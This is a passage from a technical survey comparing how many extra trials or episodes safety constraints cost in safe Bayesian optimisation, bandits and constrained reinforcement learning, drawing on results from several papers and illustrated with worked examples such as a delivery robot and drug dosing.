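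The average reward after exploration was 0.981 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 0.567 for SNO-MDP, which suggests that SNO-MDP stopped too early on this map. On artificial grids, the two methods found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP still maps the safe region first and, by the paper's own account, needs more measurements than SNO-MDP. It suits a system that can take many measurements but has little computing power. Most problems in Bayesian optimisation allow few measurements and have computing power to spare.

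### What goal direction cannot save

The avoidable measurements are those at edges of the safe region that have no bearing on the best choice. There can be many of them, as the Martian tests suggest, but the number depends on the objective. On the machine with one dial, suppose the optimiser proposes setting 8. GoOSE measures settings 1, 3 and 4 and finds a margin of zero at setting 4, so it can never certify setting 8. The optimiser then selects setting 3. The readings and the result are the same as with SafeOpt. GoOSE would have skipped the reading at setting 4 only if the optimiser had already ruled out values above 5 at every higher setting.

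Goal-directed methods also have to move toward the best choice through choices certified as safe, in steps no longer than the data allow, whereas expected improvement with constraints can go directly to it. Like SafeOpt, goal-directed methods cannot cross a gap in the safe region. For example, SBSRL's theorem compares the final policy only with policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

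Some systems cannot safely explore up to the edge of the safe region. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, with an unsafe zone ahead. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect the zone, it can no longer turn back. Their guarantee of full exploration does not cover such systems.

Caution itself can also lower reward. On ActSafe's pendulum task, the safe agent ended with a lower reward than two agents that ignored the model's uncertainty about safety. Choosing better measurements can shorten how long the agent must be this cautious, but the agent still needs a safety margin for whatever it hasn't learned.

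Trial counts also leave out the data the learner needs beforehand. In the Martian scenarios, Turchetta and colleagues adjusted their model using 1,000 measurements from random places on each map. On a real mission, these might come from satellite images. For its camera-based tasks, ActSafe had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. In one of SOOPER's tests, the conservative policy came from 2 million recorded steps. If such data comes from a simulator or old records, it may add little risk or effort. If someone has to collect it on the real machine, the unsafe trials may have happened before the count began.

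## How many more trials does it take if every trial must be safe?

A rover on unknown ground has to learn what is safe while planning its route, so it is hard to tell how much of its effort is due to safety. *Bandit* problems, named after slot machines, leave out the planning. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a noisy reward, and no trial affects which options it can try next.

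In *best-arm identification* (an "arm" is an option), the learner must name the option with the highest average reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$ of being right, in as few trials as possible. Rewards collected during the trials do not count. The number of trials needed depends mainly on the gap $\Delta$ in average reward between the best option and its rivals. The error of an average over $n$ trials shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so telling two options apart takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

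### A direct test of the price

*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety constraint to this problem. In one example, a telecommunications company tests power settings for its base stations. The cost of the test phase matters little, but customers must get a minimum quality of service throughout.

In their model, each option is a list of features. Both the reward and the safety reading are weighted sums of these features, so trying one option also gives information about the others. The learner can try any option at a reduced strength $a$ between 0 and 1, such as a lower voltage or a smaller dose, and this multiplies both the reward and the safety reading by $a$. Every option is safe at a low enough strength, and the learner knows one strength that is safe for all of them, which serves as the safe seed.

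Their method, Safe-LinGapE, has two phases. In the first, the learner tries options at random at the known safe strength for a fixed number of trials. For each option, it then calculates the greatest strength that is safe under every safety model compatible with the readings. In the second, it uses LinGapE, a method from 2018, to search for the best option at these strengths. LinGapE finds the option that looks best and its most plausible rival, then tries whichever option reveals most about the difference between them. It stops once no rival could be better by more than $\varepsilon$.

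Weak trials provide less information because the signal shrinks with the trial's strength $a$ but the noise does not. The information from a trial is proportional to $a^2$, so it takes 25 trials at strength 0.2 to learn as much as from one trial at full strength.

The first phase adds an extra term to the sample bound. Suppose the best option is safe only up to strength $a^\star$, and the first phase certifies it up to a lower strength $\hat{a}$. With high probability, the recommendation $\hat{x}$ then satisfies

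$$f^\star - f(\hat{x}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{\hat{a}}{a^\star}\Big) f^\star + \varepsilon,$$

where $f^\star$ is the best safe value. If the learner underestimates the permitted strength by 5%, it can lose 5% of the value, however well it ranks the options afterwards. Shang and colleagues therefore reserve half of the tolerance for this loss. If $f^\star = 10$ and the total tolerance is 1, the certified strength has to be within 5% of the true limit. If the tolerance is 0.5, it has to be within 2.5%, which takes about four times as many trials. The first phase thus grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The search bound, by contrast, levels off once $\varepsilon$ is well below the gaps between the options, because the learner can then tell which option is best and further accuracy costs nothing.

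For their main test, Shang and colleagues adapted a well-known hard problem with four options. The best option is worth 2 and its closest rival 1.99. The other two are worth nothing, but one isolates the feature in which the best two mainly differ. A trial of this option gives about 100 times as much information about that feature as a trial of the rival. The researchers made the option unsafe above half strength, and at half strength a trial gives only a quarter as much information as at full strength. They averaged the results over ten runs.

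| | Trials until stopping | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE, no safety constraint | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254.2 | 0% |

The safe method took about 2.2 times as many trials. Both methods began with 800 trials at strength 0.2, and it is unclear from the paper whether the totals include these. If they do, at most 58% of LinGapE's trials can have been unsafe, so the 93.5% figure must refer to the search alone. In that case, the search took 3.1 times as many trials with the safety constraint. If the totals exclude the initial trials, the whole run took 1.9 times as many trials with the constraint.

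This factor applies to a problem where the most informative option is also unsafe. If the informative options had been safe, the two searches would have been much more similar. The test also doesn't measure the extra term in the bound, because the best option is safe at full strength and both methods had the same first phase. All the extra trials came from using the informative option at half strength.

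LinGapE ignores safety even when it recommends an option, so it is not a final-safety method either. Its recommendation was safe here only because the best option happened to be safe. The factor of 2.2 therefore compares a method that keeps every trial safe with one that ignores safety. A learner that may make unsafe trials but must recommend a safe option would need some extra trials to check that the option is safe.

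### The cost of locating the limit

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) separates the trials needed to learn where the safety limit is from the trials needed to approach it carefully. In the paper's example, a scientist wants to know which of several drugs has the greatest effect at its highest safe dose. Each drug has a known safe starting dose, and its effect and toxicity both rise in proportion to the dose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every dose given in the study must stay below a toxicity limit.

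Let $r_i$ be the effect of drug $i$ per unit of toxicity, $r_\star$ the same ratio for the best drug, and $\Delta_i$ the gap between their greatest safe effects. With a noise variance of 1 and no other limit on the dose, the expected number of trials is at least

$$\frac{2}{3}\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i \ne \star}\frac{1 + r_\star^2 + r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The 1 in the numerator accounts for the trials normally needed to compare two options. The other two terms account for the trials needed to find the safety limits. If the scientist misjudges a drug's toxicity at the limit by 0.1, the estimate of its greatest safe effect is off by about $0.1\,r_i$, so uncertainty about toxicity makes it harder to tell which drug is best. In the researchers' linear test, the best drug has a ratio of 1 and its closest rival 0.6. The numerator is then 2.36 instead of 1, so finding the limits more than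 doubles the minimum number of trials needed to rule out this rival.

The bound holds even for a learner that may use every safe dose from the first trial, as long as it isn't told that these are exactly the safe doses. Wang and colleagues' method, SafeBAI-Linear, has to work its way up from the starting doses, but the number of trials it needs still matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms that depend on the starting doses and the limit. When the drugs are hard to tell apart, approaching the limit carefully therefore adds relatively few trials to those needed to locate it. A learner has to find out something about the limit anyway to give a safe final answer.

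But the bound does not cover a learner that may exceed the limit. In this linear model, doubling the dose doubles the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, so one trial at twice the limit would be as informative as four trials at the limit. LinGapE had this advantage in the test by Shang and colleagues.

In each round, SafeBAI-Linear tries every remaining drug at the highest dose certified so far and doubles the required accuracy. It drops a drug once the drug's greatest possible safe effect is below what another drug is certain to achieve, often before finding the dropped drug's highest safe dose. SafeOpt keeps looking for the highest safe dose of inferior drugs. In a simulation with 3 to 20 drugs and a curved dose response, SafeOpt needed about twice as many trials as a second method by Wang and colleagues, and neither made an unsafe trial. The researchers had to add a rule to SafeOpt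 for declaring one drug the best, and a different rule might have changed this ratio.

This second method assumes only that effect and toxicity rise with the dose, and that toxicity does not rise too fast. Readings below the toxicity limit cannot rule out a sudden jump in the effect just before it, so the learner can never prove a drug inferior without crossing the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore allow trials to exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$. Part of their sample bound grows like $1/\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$, so halving the allowed excess can quadruple that part. This makes the trade-off between the severity of violations and the number of trials explicit.

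### Allowing unsafe trials in the search

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) uses the final-safety formulation and lets the learner try unsafe options. Even the final recommendation may break the constraint by up to $\varepsilon$, so a user who cannot accept this has to tighten the limit by $\varepsilon$ beforehand.

Camilleri and colleagues' method, BESIDE, rejects an option by proving either that it is unsafe or that it is inferior, whichever is easier. Suppose there are three options and the best has a safety margin of 0.5. Option 2 is only 0.05 worse but breaks the safety limit by 0.5. Option 3 is 0.5 worse but breaks the limit by only 0.05. If the number of trials needed is proportional to one over the gap squared, with a constant of 1, proving option 2 inferior would take 400 trials, but proving it unsafe takes 4. Proving option 3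 inferior also takes 4, as does confirming that the best option is safe, so the total is 12. A learner that first settled the safety of every option would need 408 trials before comparing any rewards, 400 of them to prove option 3 unsafe.

Under the safety-first formulation, the learner is not allowed to try option 2 to find out how unsafe it is. It has to infer this from safe options with similar features or from weaker versions of option 2. It can also leave option 2 uncertified, which takes no trials, but then it cannot rule out that option 2 was safe and better.

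The sample bound for BESIDE has a safety term and an optimality term. The safety term covers the trials needed to classify options as safe or unsafe, except those the learner has already rejected as inferior. The optimality term covers the trials needed to show that the remaining options are worse than the best one known to be safe. In the worst case, the total is proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ features, times a logarithmic factor. Camilleri and colleagues show that this worst case is no harder than best-arm identification without a safety constraint. Adding more constraints barely increases the total, because each trial measures all of them. A safety constraint can still make an individual problem harder, for example if the best option is only just safe.

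| | Unsafe trials | What safety adds to the sample bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Forbidden | A first phase that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the limit restricts the best option |
| Wang and colleagues, linear version | Forbidden | The cost of locating each drug's limit, plus smaller terms for the careful approach |
| Camilleri and colleagues | Allowed | Proof that the answer is safe, and proof that some rivals are not |

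The bounds are not directly comparable, because the learner can adjust the strength or dose in the two safety-first studies but not in BESIDE's problem. All of them contain the inverse square of some gap, and *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) finds that a term of this form is also unavoidable when identifying unsafe actions in sequential problems.

In simulations, BESIDE needed up to about half as many trials as a method that classified every option as safe or unsafe before looking for the best. Classifying every option first therefore uses more trials than necessary, even when unsafe trials are allowed. The researchers also used the idea to train a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with a limit on the share of its positive predictions that are wrong. Choosing which records to label in this way met a given limit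 with about half as many labels as random selection. A safety-first rule would have no purpose here, because each trial only looks up a record's label and cannot hurt anyone.

### Keeping regret low while the safe region grows

Best-arm identification does not penalize poor results during learning. These results matter when patients receive the treatments under study or customers depend on the power grid that the learner is adjusting. Cumulative regret counts them, and it should grow more slowly than the number of trials $T$.

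*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this problem for linear rewards and a linear constraint. The best option is always available to an optimistic learner like CONFIG, so it loses only as much reward as its estimate was off. If every trial must be safe, the best option may not yet be certified as safe, and the learner then has to choose a worse one even if it knows the rewards exactly. The paper calls this additional loss the "regret of safety".

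Their method, Safe-LUCB, starts with $T'$ random trials in a small region known to be safe, then makes optimistic choices within the certified set. The length the first phase needs depends on the *safety gap*, which is how far the best choice stays below the limit. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, a number of random trials proportional to $\log T$ is enough to certify the best choice. After that there is no regret of safety, and total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate without a constraint.

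If the best choice lies exactly at the limit, the certified set never quite includes it. After $T'$ random trials, the edge of the certified set is still about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ away from the limit, and each later trial may lose a similar amount. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is about

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}.$$

Lengthening the first phase increases the first term and reduces the second. A $T'$ proportional to $T^{2/3}$ balances them best and gives a total of the same order. For a million trials, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The ratio between them grows with $T$, so requiring safety here doesn't multiply the total by a fixed factor.

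In 2019, Amani and colleagues left open whether a better method could improve on $T^{2/3}$. Reviewing the field in 2022, Camilleri and colleagues wrote that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is attainable in linear problems with safety constraints. The methods they cite differ in their assumptions, and some satisfy the constraint only on average, so those results don't settle the question for the exact problem Safe-LUCB addresses.

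### When safety depends on one variable in a known direction

In a linear problem, safe random trials in one place give information about the safety limit everywhere. With a Gaussian process, the learner has to measure close to any point it wants to certify as safe, and the points it measures may be very poor choices. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, identify this as the main reason few safety-first methods keep cumulative regret low.

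They avoid the problem when one variable $s$ affects safety in a known direction, such as the dose of one drug in a combination, where toxicity rises with the dose. The other variables, $x$, can affect safety in any way, and the effect of the treatment does not have to rise with $s$. Setting $s = 0$ must be safe for every $x$. Each $x$ then has a single safe range of $s$ that starts at zero. There are no gaps to cross, so the learner can be measured against the best safe choice overall instead of the best reachable one. The machine with one dial does not meet these conditions, because its settings become safe again at 7.

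M-SafeOpt also requires the fastest rate $L_f$ at which the objective can rise with $s$ and the slowest rate $L'_g$ at which toxicity rises with it. Together, these rates limit how much better a safe but uncertified dose could be. Suppose the toxicity of the highest certified dose is uncertain by 0.1, and toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose. The true limit is then at most $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ units higher. If the objective rises by at most 3 per unit, no dose in between can be better than the certified one by more than 0.6. If another combination is certain to beat the certified dose's objective plus 0.6, and this combination's other certified doses are no better than that, the learner drops this combination without finding its limit.

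The same calculation gives the regret bound. The potential gain beyond the certified dose is at most $L_f/L'_g$ times the uncertainty about toxicity, and the learner reduces this uncertainty whenever it measures there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cumulative regret is at most of the order

$$\Big(1 + \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\Big)\Big(\beta^g_T\sqrt{T\gamma^g_T} + \beta^f_T\sqrt{T\gamma^f_T}\Big),$$

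where $f$ marks the quantities for the objective and $g$ those for toxicity. For the squared exponential kernel, this grows more slowly than $T$. If toxicity hardly changes with the dose, $L'_g$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless, because the learner cannot tell how far away the limit is.

Losalka and Scarlett simulated a trial of two drugs whose combined effect peaks at a medium dose. M-SafeOpt's average regret fell steadily over 80 trials, and it never tried an unsafe dose. A version of SafeOpt for separate objectives and constraints kept returning to poor doses near the safety limit, so its average regret did not fall in the same way. When the researchers looked for the best dose of one drug at each dose of the other, the SafeOpt version also found good doses, but it treated the simulated patients less well than M-SafeOpt did while it was learning.

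### Fewer crashes without a safety guarantee

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, April 2026) compares SafeOpt with CrashPBO, a method that allows crashes. In preferential optimisation, a person watches two trials and says which was better, so nobody has to define a numerical objective. CrashPBO also lets the person report a crash, meaning any unwanted behaviour from which the system can recover. It then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one. This lowers the predicted value of settings near the crashed one but does not forbid them.

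The researchers used four standard test functions with two to eight dimensions and random functions with one to eight. They ran every method from 20 starting points, with ten trials per dimension. Trials in about half of each search space counted as crashes. The table shows averages over all functions for the setting where the person compares each new trial with the best one so far.

| | Final performance (normalised) | Share of trials that crashed |
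|---|---|---|
| CrashPBO | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 11% |
| Same method without crash reports (EUBO) | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 30% |

Crash reports prevented 63% of the crashes without reducing performance. When each comparison used two new trials instead, the crash rate fell only from 18% to 12%.

SafeOpt received numerical readings, which contain more information than comparisons. On the random functions, where it had the correct model parameters, it had few crashes but performed no better than random search because it explored little. On the standard functions, the researchers had to guess the parameters. SafeOpt sometimes stayed stuck in its initial safe region, and with the wrong parameters it had slightly more crashes than CrashPBO, which offers no safety guarantee. With a budget this small, requiring every trial to be safe reduced performance.

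Two features of the test favoured CrashPBO. A trial counted as a crash when its performance was below a threshold, so looking for good settings also meant avoiding crashes. The test also fixed the multiplier for SafeOpt's confidence bounds at 2, a choice that Fiedler and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable. A larger multiplier would probably have prevented some crashes but slowed SafeOpt down further.

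Menn and colleagues also tried CrashPBO on real robots, without SafeOpt. In 20 trials at swinging itself upright, a small pendulum failed 4 times with CrashPBO, 8 times without crash reports and 9 times with random search. With an extra weight attached, it failed 6, 8 and 12 times. Three people then each used 15 trials to tune a quadcopter's backflip to their taste, with two or three crashes each. The median crashed trial took 75 seconds, including the reset, and the median successful one took 25, so each crash took up time that could have gone to about two more flips.

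## Does a safety constraint make reinforcement learning slower?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, each action changes the state in which the agent chooses next, so an action that looks harmless can lead to trouble several steps later. Theorists usually model this as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which every step brings a reward and a cost. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost per episode within a limit $b$.

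Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of ten steps, and each step in a crowded aisle has a cost of 1. The limit $b$ on the average total cost per trip is 5. The safest possible policy averages 3, which is 2 below the limit. This gap is the *Slater constant*, $\zeta = \max_\pi q(\pi)$, where $q(\pi)$ is $b$ minus the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If $\zeta$ is small, even the safest policy has an expected total cost close to the limit.

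The robot's owner might require only that the final policy meets the limit, or that every policy the robot follows while learning meets it too.

### When only the final policy has to be safe

Theorists distinguish two versions of the first requirement. *Relaxed feasibility* lets the final policy $\hat\pi$ exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, and *strict feasibility* allows no excess:

$$\text{relaxed: } q(\hat\pi) \ge -\varepsilon, \qquad \text{strict: } q(\hat\pi) \ge 0.$$

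In both versions, the expected reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of what the best policy that meets the limit would earn. Neither version restricts the policies used during learning, so strict feasibility is the final-safety formulation applied to policies.

In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved how many episodes are enough for each. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are

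$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed bound is the same as a known lower bound for agents with no safety constraint, so a constraint that the final policy may break slightly barely slows learning. The strict bound is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. For the robot, $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 2$, so the factor is 25. If the safest policy averaged 4.5 steps in crowded aisles instead of 3, $\zeta$ would be 0.5 and the factor would be 400.

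The factor comes from the safety margin that an uncertain learner needs. The robot only has an estimate of each policy's cost, so to be sure of meeting the limit of 5 it has to aim for a lower limit, $5 - \Delta$. Aiming lower costs reward. Suppose the best policy averages exactly 5. One way to get its cost down by $\Delta$ is to follow the safest policy on a random share $\Delta/\zeta$ of trips and the best policy on the rest. Each trip with the safest policy loses at most $H$ in reward, because a step is worth at most 1, so the average loss is at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. Liu and colleagues keep this loss to half the tolerance by setting

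$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\,\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the robot's margin is 0.05, which means it follows the safest policy on 2.5% of trips. Its cost estimates then have to be accurate to about 0.05. In the relaxed version, the algorithm can loosen the limit by $\varepsilon/2 = 0.25$, so its estimates can be five times as rough. The number of episodes grows with the square of the accuracy, so the strict version needs about $5^2 = 25$ times as many.

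The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a weighted cost. It raises the weight when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. To encourage exploration, it overestimates the rewards and underestimates the costs of actions it has seldom tried, so learning episodes can break the limit. For each new episode, the final policy follows a randomly chosen policy from those used during learning. The guarantee covers only their average, so some of them may be unsafe if others are safe enough to compensate. The strict version also needs $\zeta$ as an input, which someone has to know or estimate.

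A lower bound with the same dependence on $\zeta$ comes from Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, who studied a different setting. Their learner has a simulator and can ask what happens after any action in any state. Their problems also have no fixed end, but each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon. They built a family of problems that differ only in one transition probability, and showed that any learner needs at least on the order of

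$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

samples to tell them apart. A slight error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe, and the learner then has to settle for one that is much worse.

Liu and colleagues extend this bound to episodes of length $H$. They argue that exploring in real episodes cannot be easier than using a simulator, because a simulator can generate the same episodes. The factor of $1/\zeta^2$ is therefore probably unavoidable in the worst case, although the proof was not written for their setting. Many problems are easier than the worst case. If the robot's best policy averages only 4 steps in crowded aisles, lowering the limit to 4.95 loses no reward, and rough cost estimates are enough to show the policy is safe.

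Two papers from 2025 extend the comparison, both for learners with a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers an agent that runs indefinitely, with a limit on its average cost per step. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the paper's sample bound by $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is now the slack per step. The robot's slack of 2 over ten steps is 0.2 per step, which again gives a factor of 25. The paper also proves lower bounds that contain $1/\zeta^2$, though one applies only to learners that sample every action in every state equally often.

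Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, consider problems with $d$ constraints. Their relaxed bound grows in proportion to $d$ and their strict bound in proportion to $d^3$, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 27. They prove no lower bounds, so a better analysis might reduce these factors. In the bandit problem of Camilleri and colleagues, where one trial measured every constraint, extra constraints required almost no additional trials.

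### When every learning policy has to be safe

Methods for the second requirement start from a *baseline policy*, which is safe but usually mediocre and serves as the safe seed. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent also knows the baseline's expected cost, which is below the limit by a margin $m$. If the robot's baseline averages 4 steps in crowded aisles, $m = 1$. The margin cannot exceed $\zeta$, the margin of the safest policy.

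DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". The agent counts how often each action has led to each next state and builds confidence intervals from the counts. It then uses its uncertainty in three ways:

- It is pessimistic about cost. Each action's estimated cost gets a penalty, which is large if the agent has seldom tried the action. A policy qualifies only if its total cost, including penalties, is within the limit.
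- It is optimistic about reward. The same uncertain actions get a bonus, because the penalty alone would discourage the agent from ever trying them.
- It is optimistic about the environment. Among all the transition probabilities that fit the data, it plans with those that allow the best result.

The bonus has to be larger than the penalty. For uncertainty about where an action leads, the bonus is $H/m$ times as large as the penalty, or ten times as large for the robot. Like $H/\zeta$ above, this ratio limits how much reward the agent can lose for each unit of caution about cost.

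At first the penalties are so large that no policy passes the pessimistic test, not even the baseline. The agent therefore follows the baseline, which is independently known to be safe, for on the order of $S^2AH^4/m^2$ episodes. In the smallest test problem, with three states, two actions and six steps, this is about 4,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After that, the baseline passes the test and the agent begins to choose its own policies.

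With high probability, every policy in the run meets the cost limit, and after $K$ episodes the cumulative regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{H^3 S}{m}\sqrt{AK}.$$

The corresponding bound for OptCMDP, a 2020 method that is allowed to break the limit while learning, is $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. Requiring safety throughout multiplies the regret bound by $H/m$. Because regret grows with the square root of $K$, it takes $H^2/m^2$ times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode. For the robot, this factor is 100. If its baseline were the safest possible policy, the factor would be 25, the same as for strict feasibility. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the real difference could be smaller.

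The experiments show the same ordering. In one, a wireless base station streamed media to a device and tried to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but could use its fast service in only half of the steps on average. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP had the lowest regret but exceeded the limit substantially. DOPE never exceeded it, and its regret began to level off after growing steadily at first. OptPess-LP, an earlier safe method with a similar theoretical guarantee, was so conservative that it kept returning to the baseline for much longer. DOPE met the same limit with far less regret, so much of OptPess-LP's slowness came from the method rather than the constraint.

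Bura and colleagues also varied the baseline. According to the theorem, a baseline closer to the limit should make learning slower, because $m$ is smaller. In the experiments, these less conservative baselines led to somewhat lower regret. They probably earned more reward during the early episodes, when the agent could follow only the baseline, and the bound does not account for this.

### Exploring before the reward is known

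*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict all this, even though it also requires every learning policy to be safe. In *reward-free* reinforcement learning, the agent first explores without a reward signal. It then receives a reward function and must find a near-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. This is useful when engineers want to try many reward functions or adjust the reward by hand until the agent behaves as they want.

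SWEET keeps a bound on how wrong its model could be about each policy. The agent follows the baseline until the model is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is safe with some room to spare. After that, it considers every policy whose estimated cost plus possible error is within the limit, and follows the one with the largest possible error. It stops exploring when that error is small enough.

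To handle any reward function, and possibly a new cost limit, the agent also needs to know about policies that it was not allowed to follow. It can learn about them by mixing. Suppose the robot's baseline averages 4 steps in crowded aisles and another policy averages 9. A policy that chooses the second one at random on every fifth trip averages

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5,$$

which just meets the limit. The robot can therefore gather data on the dangerous policy at a fifth of the normal rate. Huang and colleagues use a general form of this argument to show that if the model is accurate for all the allowed policies, it cannot be very inaccurate for any other policy. The argument only works because the limit applies to an expected cost. One trip in five is far over it.

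They scale rewards and costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. On this scale, the robot's Slater constant is 0.2 and its baseline's margin $m$ is 0.1. Without a safety constraint, the best known methods need about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the constraint applies only to exploration, SWEET needs about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{m^2}\right).$$

The baseline's margin appears only in the second term, which does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot's first term is 100 times the second, so a modest baseline adds only 1%. But in DOPE's bound, the margin multiplies the regret no matter how long the agent learns.

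But the bound still includes the factor $1/\zeta^2$, which is 25 for the robot. The title's "nearly no additional" means that, if the slack is treated as a constant, the number of episodes grows with $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ as it does without a constraint. If the policy computed afterwards must also meet a cost limit exactly, the bound gains another factor of the same kind. With a slack of 0.2 in both phases, the total factor is 625.

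The comparison also uses a demanding baseline, reward-free exploration. An agent that knows the reward from the start needs on the order of $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on this scale, and reward-free exploration takes about $S$ times as many even without a safety constraint. Learning safely slows an agent less if it has to learn the whole environment anyway than if it could have focused on the reward.

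Huang and colleagues have a second version for environments with too many states to count separately. It explores partly by taking random actions, and a smaller baseline margin allows fewer of them, which slows learning. The main term is therefore multiplied by $1/m^2$, which for the robot is another factor of 100.

### Limits on every step

A limit on expected total cost lets an agent make up for a dangerous step with several harmless ones. A *step-wise* constraint prevents this by requiring every action's average cost to stay below a threshold. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (October 2026) shows that such a constraint can make one part of learning easier and another harder.

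A safety constraint can make the reward easier to learn. An agent needs more episodes to compare policies when their total reward varies more by chance. Let $\text{Var}^\star$ be the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. A stricter constraint leaves fewer safe policies, so it can lower $\text{Var}^\star$ but never raise it. Suppose an episode contains four fair coin tosses, each worth 1 or 0. The total then has a variance of 1. If the constraint rules out the actions that lead to three of the tosses, the variance falls to 0.25.

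The harder part is finding out which actions are safe. An action is unsafe if its average cost is above the threshold, or if it can lead to a state from which no safe course remains. Identifying the first kind takes a number of tries proportional to one over the squared excess, so an action 0.1 above the threshold takes about 100 tries. Identifying the second kind can take much longer. For example, an action may be harmless in itself but lead, one time in 50, to a state where the only available action is 0.1 above the threshold. The agent has to reach that state about 100 times to be sure, which takes about 5,000 tries of the original action. The *identification complexity* $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of these numbers over all unsafe actions that an agent could come across while behaving safely.

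The paper's algorithm, SVAE, keeps every action that could still be safe and plans optimistically among them. In slightly simplified form, its cumulative regret after $K$ episodes is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\text{Var}^\star} + S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K, \mathcal{C}\}} + S^2AH^2.$$

In the coin-toss example, the safety constraint halves the first term. The second term is the regret from identifying unsafe actions, and it stops growing once $K$ reaches $\mathcal{C}$. After that, total regret hardly grows if the safe policies' rewards have no random variation. An agent that plans to run for a very long time may therefore save more regret through lower variance than identification adds, while an agent with few episodes mostly bears the added regret.

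A lower bound confirms that both effects are real. For any algorithm, there are problems in which regret is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\text{Var}^\star} + \sqrt{SAH\min\{K, \mathcal{C}\}}.$$

The first terms match. The second is smaller than SVAE's by a factor of $H\sqrt{S}$, so the exact price of identification is still open.

SVAE needs no baseline policy, because it may choose unsafe actions while it learns. The paper bounds the total amount by which these actions exceed the safety threshold at about $H\sqrt{SAK}$ plus a constant. If every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total grows only logarithmically with $K$. Both bounds count only the excesses, so safe steps don't offset unsafe ones. An agent that must avoid unsafe actions from the first episode could not use SVAE, which identifies them mostly by trying them.

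### Limits on the probability of a bad run

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode may go badly. The robot's owner might require that at most 10% of trips include more than 5 steps in crowded aisles. The mixed policy from the reward-free example meets the average limit but violates this constraint, because it takes the dangerous route on 20% of trips.

Chance constraints are harder to compute with than average costs, because the probability of a bad run depends on everything that happens during it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) handles this by having the agent track how much of its cost budget is left. The learner can then calculate the probability of exceeding the budget for each combination of state, remaining budget and time, working backwards from the end one step at a time. At each step, it assumes the worst transition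 probabilities that still fit the data. It also rounds every cost up and the starting budget down, so the calculation errs toward overestimating the risk. The learner can use the same data to check any number of policies without testing each one separately.

In this September 2026 paper, a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

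and a matching lower bound shows that both terms are necessary. The final policy meets the chance constraint exactly. Its reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy whose probability of a bad run stays at least $\rho$ below the permitted level.

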